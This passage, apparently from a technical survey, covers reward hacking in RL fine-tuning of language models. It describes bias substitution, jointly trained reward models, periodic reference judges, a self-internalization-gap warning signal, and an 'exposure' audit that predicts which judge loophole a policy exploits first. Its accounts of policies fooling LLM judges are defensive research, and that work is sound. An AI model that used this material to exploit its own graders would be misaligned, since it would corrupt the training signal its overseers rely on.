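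Successfully correcting one bias may create other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes GRPO runs that trained a small Llama policy on general prompts with a recent reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the answers, but they also became more overconfident and less accurate on open factual questions. Overconfidence and accuracy did not change in the runs without the penalty, and each setting had four runs, so the penalty is very likely the cause. Perhaps the policy shortened its answers by dropping caveats.

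The same paper proves that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a mitigation has removed a bias or just moved it elsewhere. The researchers surveyed 30 published mitigation methods and found none with enough reported evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the corrected reward and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

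### Training on separate attributes

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, jointly train two outputs of a reward model. One learns from pairs of answers with the preferred answer marked, and the other learns to predict scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Both use the same internal representation of the answer, so learning the attributes also changes the information available to the preference output.

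In the hardest test, the policy's prompts came from a different source than the reward model's preference data. The policy and the reward models used to train it had 2 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model provided reference scores. Under PPO, the reference score fell for a policy trained with ODIN but kept rising for one trained with the joint model. The joint model's preference output alone worked about as well as the average of its two outputs, which suggests most of the benefit comes from the shared training. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter reward model, the ordinary version showed no clear hacking either.

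Joint training's advantage on ordinary chat is uncertain. With 40,000 preference pairs, it raised the average score on RewardBench, a test on fixed pairs of answers, from 64.2 to 71.0. The largest gain was on safety (66.2 to 81.1), while the easier of the two chat categories rose only from 94.7 to 96.1. The main tests included no human comparisons of the trained policies, and the reference model was trained on data from the same collection as the policy's prompts.

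Joint training adds no scoring computation during reinforcement learning, because one pass through the model produces both outputs. The extra work comes beforehand, when people or a capable model have to supply the attribute scores.

### Grading the run with a reference judge

A team can also leave the reward alone and have a second judge grade the policy at intervals, checking whether its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. If the second judge is always too harsh, all its scores will be lower, but that can't make them fall during training. Errors that grow as the policy's style changes could, so someone should still read the answers.

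The reference judge should come from a different model family, because related models may share errors. A judge from a different family can still be fooled, as gpt-oss-120b was by policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Grading regularly with the better judge costs less than using it for every rollout, but the cost isn't negligible. In *Rubric Dropout*, the reference judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. The medical evaluation used 1,000 prompts every 20 steps, an average of 50 per training step. If the texts are equally long, that costs about as much as 1,000 extra calls to the training judge at every step. Mahmoud and colleagues used only 300 prompts every 25 steps, but with a panel of three expensive judges.

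A reference judge that uses the same rubric as the training judge will also miss what the rubric omits, as the panel did in the medical run. Some of the periodic grading should therefore omit the rubric.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalization gap*. At each check, the policy receives the rubric in its system prompt and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The same policy then computes the average log-probability per token of every answer twice, once with the rubric and once without it:

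$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. If the gap stops shrinking or widens again, the policy has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric, even if the training judge's score is still rising.

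In the four main medical and science runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing is better evidence. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak training judge's own score gave no such signal. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

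The gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, not how good the rubric is. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end even though judges without the rubric rated the answers as worse than before, so a team relying on the gap would have kept training.

### Auditing a judge before training

These checks detect a problem only after training has started to go wrong. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, published in November, try to predict it. A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces the pattern by chance and the judge then rewards it. For each suspected pattern, they therefore measure how often the starting policy produces it ($p$) and how often the judge wrongly accepts it ($a$). With $N$ rollouts per step, the pattern's *exposure* is

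$$E = N\,p\,a$$

which is the number of undeserved rewards expected per step. With 256 rollouts, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. One that appears in 4% and fools it half the time has an exposure of 5.1. Testing the judge alone would point to the first pattern, but the audit predicts that the policy will exploit the second one first.

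The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with seven different judges. To detect when a judge had accepted a wrong answer, they checked the answers with a separate program that was not used to train the policy. The starting policy almost never produced the 14 known kinds of pattern, so they first fine-tuned it on small amounts of them. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone identified that pattern in 6 runs, and the policy's habits alone identified it in 2.

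The researchers then recorded predictions before ten more training runs. The predictions were right in all six runs with only two planted patterns, and in three of the four runs where a rule blocked one pattern. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers was a worse predictor of exploitation than guessing.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where group normalisation gives each undeserved reward more influence. In a group of eight rollouts with a share $q$ accepted, an accepted answer gets an advantage of

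$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is about 1.9 on the hard problems, where the judge accepts 20% of the answers, and 0.7 on the easy ones, where it accepts 65%.

Blocking a loophole may delay exploitation only briefly. When the researchers blocked the pattern that a policy had exploited first, the policy exploited another, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than it had without the block. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a different pattern later replaced it.

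The audit takes little compute, since sampling the starting policy took about 5% as many answers as one training run. Applying it to chat would require a list of suspected patterns and a reference judge to decide when acceptance is wrong. Planting patterns might not be necessary, because chat models already produce headings, lists and compliments often enough to measure. Lyu and colleagues tested only mathematics, so it is unknown how well exposure predicts problems with style or formatting.

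### Costs and the failures they address

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping criteria at random | Shortcuts that satisfy the same criteria at every step | Almost none |
| Adding criteria | Tricks that someone has already noticed | Finding the tricks and writing the criteria |
| CALIF | Answers that pass a program's checks but neglect the request | One extra pass of the frozen model per rollout |
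| ODIN and its successors | A reward model's preference for length or other named features | Retraining or correcting the reward model |
| Joint training on attributes | A reward model that relies on superficial cues | Scores for each attribute |
| Periodic reference grading | Falling quality while the training score rises | Hundreds of expensive verdicts per check |
| Self-internalization gap | Progress on the rubric that has stopped | About 3,000 answers from the policy per check |
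| Exposure audit | The known loophole that a policy will probably find first | About 4,000 answers and tests of the judge |

A team whose open-weight LLM judge writes its verdict as text can't use ODIN or joint training directly, because both change the numerical outputs of a reward model. If the judge uses a rubric, dropout and extra criteria are the easiest changes to the reward. If the judge often misgrades, neither is a substitute for a more accurate one. Gates and constraints can limit how much the policy gains from a high judge score, but they don't make the score more accurate.

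If the team can run only one check during training, periodic grading by an unrelated judge, partly without the rubric, is the most broadly useful because it can reveal a decline from any cause, including a gap in the rubric. The team can then go back to the best checkpoint. *Rubric Dropout* suggests that going back would have preserved more quality than continuing to train with dropout, and the two can be combined.
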